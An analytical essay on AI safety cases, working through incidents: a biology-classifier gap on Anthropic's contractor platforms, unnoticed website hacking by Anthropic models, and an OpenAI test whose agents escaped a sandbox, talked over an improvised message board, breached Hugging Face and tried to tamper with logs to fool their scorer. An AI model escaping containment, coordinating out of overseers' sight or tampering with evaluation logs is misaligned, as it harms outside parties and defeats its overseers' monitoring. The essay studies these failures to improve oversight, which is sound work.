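Losing the evidence differs from the other failures because it affects how long they last. Suppose a developer initially estimates a 5% chance that its classifier is off somewhere, and working logs would have a 95% chance of revealing the gap within a year. If a year passes and the logs show no gap, the chance that one exists falls to about 0.3%. But if the fault that causes the gap also turns off the logs, they will show no gap whether or not one exists, so the chance is still 5%. A developer who doesn't know that the fault also turns off the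 logs will wrongly lower its estimate to about 0.3%.

### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

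The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they flagged, so reviewers received no flags. The only way to find harmful conversations was to go back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic could not argue that the contractors were trustworthy, either. Outside vendors had vetted them, and by Anthropic's account many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It thinks someone who wanted to make a weapon could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

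None of this refuted the published figures for the classifiers, which describe how often running classifiers miss harmful requests or how hard testers find it to get past them. A classifier that never runs misses every harmful request, however well it does in tests.

The other three kinds of failure in the table all occurred. The step from the classifiers to the whole system failed because the classifiers did not cover these platforms. The argument also omitted this route, since Anthropic acknowledges that its February report had not treated the platforms as a source of risk. And because logs were missing, Anthropic lacked the evidence that would most easily have revealed the gap. Doubling the size of the classifier tests or halving the classifiers' miss rate would not have helped Anthropic find it.

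### What the later review could recover

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people on these platforms had written during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

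This is decent evidence, and Anthropic could get it only because the transcripts still existed. Its strength depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises harmful conversations. If the model catches 80% of them, the chance that it would miss both of two is only 4%. If it catches only 20% of well-disguised ones, it could easily have missed a dozen.

The red-teaming transcripts are a weaker point. Anthropic says a red-teaming job would have given a would-be attacker the access they needed, and such a person's requests would look like ordinary work. Finding nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 transcripts shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most about 35 of the 378 were concerning. Reading the other 348 might not help much, because a transcript doesn't record why somebody made a request.

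Anthropic raised its February risk verdict from "very low" to "low", even though a review had found no harm. The verdict concerned weapons of known types, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report. The verdict was about the risk the company was running in February, which could have been higher than first judged even if no harm resulted.

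The discovery also bears on safeguards unrelated to these platforms. Anthropic writes that it now thinks other unknown problems of the same kind are more likely. Some invented numbers show why this is reasonable. Suppose a company is either careful, and leaves the classifier off one route in 100, or careless, and leaves it off one in ten. A board that is 90% sure the company is careful expects 0.38 gaps among 20 routes. An auditor then checks one further route, chosen at random, and finds a gap. The board should now put the chance that the company is careless at about 53% and expect 1.15 gaps among the 20, even if the company closes the gap the auditor found.

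A second failure on the same platforms supports this. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the unauthorized access had been possible for several weeks. A claim about how fast the company responds would have been true, but of little use before the tip arrived.

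### Working back from an incident

Anthropic found the classifier gap and could then work out which claims it affected. Developers often have to reason in the other direction, starting from an incident that shows a claim near the top of the argument was false. Something below that claim must have been wrong, but the incident may not show what.

Suppose a system claim needs three independent assumptions, which the developer holds with 99%, 95% and 90% confidence. An incident then proves that at least one of them is false. The chance that the weakest assumption is false rises from 10% to 65%, the next from 5% to 33%, and the strongest from 1% to about 7%. The developer should check the weakest first, but there is about a one in three chance that it is true and the fault is elsewhere. The calculation also holds only if the fault is among the three assumptions the developer wrote down.

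Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" without tying its doubt to a particular claim. The company still thought its eight claims probably supported "very low", but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Senior people at the company disagreed about the decision.

Bloomfield's formula shows how the change can be reasonable even if every claim looks as good as before. Suppose the yearly risk is one in 100,000 if the argument is sound and one in 1,000 if it isn't. If confidence in the argument as a whole drops from 99% to 95%, the expected risk triples, from about 2 in 100,000 to about 6 in 100,000. But since the lost confidence isn't attached to any claim, nobody can tell what evidence would restore it.

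Some of the incidents were Anthropic's own. thezvi points out that three cases of its models hacking real websites went unnoticed until a large review, prompted by the events at OpenAI. At least three parts of Anthropic's argument could be at fault:

- The claim that monitoring would catch at least one of many harmful attempts looks weaker, because here it caught none of them at the time.
- The incidents took place in other organisations' test environments, so the monitors might be perfectly good but not have been running there.
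- The list of threats might be incomplete. The August report has no separate threat model for cyberattacks, which thezvi finds odd.

Most of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its models are bad at hiding what they do. That claim is compatible with all three explanations. A model that is bad at hiding its actions can still go unnoticed if nobody is monitoring it, so even someone certain of the claim should be less reassured by it than before.

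Anthropic responded by extending its monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents, and by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. This suggests that it thought coverage was a large part of the problem.

Outsiders have less information. In its review of the August report, Claude objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the incidents that revealed the most about its models' alignment. Readers can't tell which claims that incident affects.

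### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards so the tests would show what the models could really do, and relied on a sandbox to keep them isolated. The models escaped the sandbox and, looking for answers to the test, broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

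A safety case for running these tests would have needed at least four claims: that the agents could not reach the internet, that they worked separately, that monitoring would detect a failure of either condition, and that staff would then stop the test. OpenAI's technical report lets readers trace what happened to each claim.

| Date | What OpenAI observed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
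| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the software service that hosted the board | OpenAI shut the service down, repaired it, and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on the same service | Staff stopped the tests, and connected them to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

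The breach took place between July 11 and 13, so OpenAI had evidence against the first two claims more than six weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also points to the June 27 alert. Monitoring worked that day, but the argument failed at its last step, when staff let the test continue. In July, monitoring failed too. Hugging Face had announced the breach three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

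Repairing the service was not enough to make the safety argument sound again. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, but by July 8 agents had reached the internet again, and they went on to exploit a different, previously unknown flaw. Some of these agents had also trained during the weeks when they had access to the message board and the internet. The original failure had therefore affected the models as well as the service, and updating the service could not undo what the models had learned.

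OpenAI says the incident required three conditions: impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them off course. It calls this combination rare and the incident an outlier, but the conditions tended to occur together, as misses by similar classifiers do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Models that worked for longer were also more likely to use the board.

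Almost every part of the argument changed afterwards. OpenAI stopped training and running the main model involved and began rebuilding its research network with several independent barriers. It extended monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and testing of its leading models, and began defining which warning signs require escalation and who can halt a test. On August 18 it said it would slow model development during the overhaul, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). A response this broad makes sense when several faults contributed and fixing one might not have been enough.

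The incident does less to undermine claims about OpenAI's products. The models were running without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviews that customers' versions have. In early experiments after the incident, the standing instructions and other software from OpenAI's products made models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI checked. These results come from replaying a known failure, so they are better evidence about a repeat of the July incident than about whatever agents try next. Still, concluding from the breach that ChatGPT's filters don't work would be the same mistake as concluding that Anthropic's classifier figures were false.

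OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but an earlier alert helps only if somebody stops the test, and the alert of June 27 came two weeks before the breach.

### What the absence of observed harm can still show

Seeing no harm is evidence that none occurred only to the extent that someone would have noticed it. If each harmful event has an independent probability d of being noticed, the chance that nobody notices any of n events is (1 − d)^n. If nobody has noticed any and d is 100%, none occurred. If d is 50%, we can be 95% confident that there were no more than four, and if d is 10%, no more than 28. If d is zero, there is no upper bound.

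Finding a gap means setting d close to zero for the traffic inside it. The record for the rest of the traffic is still useful evidence, unless the same fault affects it too. Anthropic could no longer count the lack of flags on contractors' conversations as evidence, but the lack of flags elsewhere still had some value. The later review raised d for the contractors' conversations by an amount that depends on how many of the harmful ones Sonnet 5 would recognise.

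Abuse may have gone undetected during the gap. Anthropic finds people abusing its models where it does look, and its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, a period that overlaps with the gap.

The absence of a mass attack still counts as evidence if a gap in the logs is discovered, because such an attack would be obvious without them. But it is weak evidence, and weaker still for recent conversations, since turning answers into a weapon takes time.

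Reviews after the fact can also miss incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and kinds of test its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The office was right to ask, because if the review would catch three-quarters of such incidents, finding three suggests that it missed about one, and runs outside the review could contain any number.

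The outside investigation of the OpenAI incident faced a similar limit. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried it out, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigation covered July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined, although agents had been leaving one another messages since May. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some tried to tamper with logs to trick the program that scored them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. If one had succeeded, the agents themselves would have removed evidence, and investigators would have had much less reason to trust a clean record.

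### Would the proposed remedies have caught these failures?

One remedy is to search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, before relying on it. People who look only for support tend to find it, a bias that *CoDefeater* (2024) illustrates with the Nimrod crash. The paper examines whether language models can help analysts find defeaters they would otherwise miss.

A good search could have caught the classifier gap, because "Which people use these models without passing through the classifiers?" is an obvious question and an honest answer would have exposed the missing route. But a reviewer who had only the February report, whether a person or a language model, could not have known how a setting on the contractors' platforms worked. Access to internal information matters more here than imagination. The Claude model that reviewed the August draft could read internal messages, documents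 and code, and it reached its criticisms in 24 minutes, including that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. The search would have helped OpenAI less, because its staff had already seen agents communicating without taking this as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement.

Another remedy is to attach a measurement to each assumption and monitor it while the system runs. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how to do this in AdvoCATE, a software tool for building safety cases. Engineers link indicators to the relevant claims, assumptions, requirements and evidence, so that when an indicator changes, they can trace it directly to the part of the argument it affects.

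Comparing the number of recorded classifier verdicts with the number of answers would probably have caught the classifier gap within days, because the contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges a day and the verdict count would have been at or near zero. The comparison fails if somebody leaves a service out, or if the answers are missing from the logs too. The developer can avoid both problems by counting answers on the computers that run the model instead of relying on each product's logs. Anthropic's three hacking incidents show the need for a similar indicator, the number of internet connections from tests that should have none.

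OpenAI needed a stopping rule as well as an indicator. The June 27 alert in effect indicated that the agents were no longer isolated, and staff looked into it. But they had not set a rule in advance that the test had to stop if agents communicated outside approved channels. With such a rule, OpenAI would have stopped the test two weeks before the breach, and perhaps as early as May.

Rules like this are disruptive if the indicators are noisy. A developer with 50 indicators, each of which gives a false alarm once in 200 days, will have a false alarm every four days on average. Staff who have to halt work each time will soon look for reasons not to. It is probably better to have indicators with automatic consequences only for the few assumptions on which most of the argument depends.

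The most ambitious proposal is a dynamic safety case, in which the developer keeps revising the argument as the system and the evidence change. OpenAI's technical report supports this idea, warning that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, because systems change quickly and people introduce gaps by accident. Anthropic's risk reports are a slow version of this. Revision helps when new information reaches the people who maintain the argument. But the February report appeared nine months into the classifier gap and missed it, and more frequent reports with the same list of routes would have missed it too.

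A dynamic safety case would have been most useful to OpenAI on July 7, when testing resumed. It would have required somebody to argue afresh that the agents were isolated, given that they had just taken control of a service inside the supposed boundary. Repairing the known flaws would not have been enough. The same question would have come up under OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs, in which a serious new problem triggers a plan for pausing every run that relies on the affected argument.

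Of the three remedies, indicators with fixed consequences seem the most likely to have caught both failures in time, and searching for defeaters is the best way to discover which indicators are missing. For the assumption that failed at Anthropic, the developer in the running example could write an entry like this, with invented numbers:

> The assumption is that, on every route, at least 99.9% of the chatbot's answers pass through the output classifier. The indicator is the number of recorded verdicts divided by the number of answers, as counted by the computers that run the chatbot. If any route falls below 99.9% for an hour, it closes automatically, and the output classifier's guarantee for that route, the system claim about novices and the outcome claim all count as unsupported. Miss rates measured on test sets still stand. Before the route reopens, somebody who did not make the repair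 must review the transcripts from the gap and look for the same fault on every other route.
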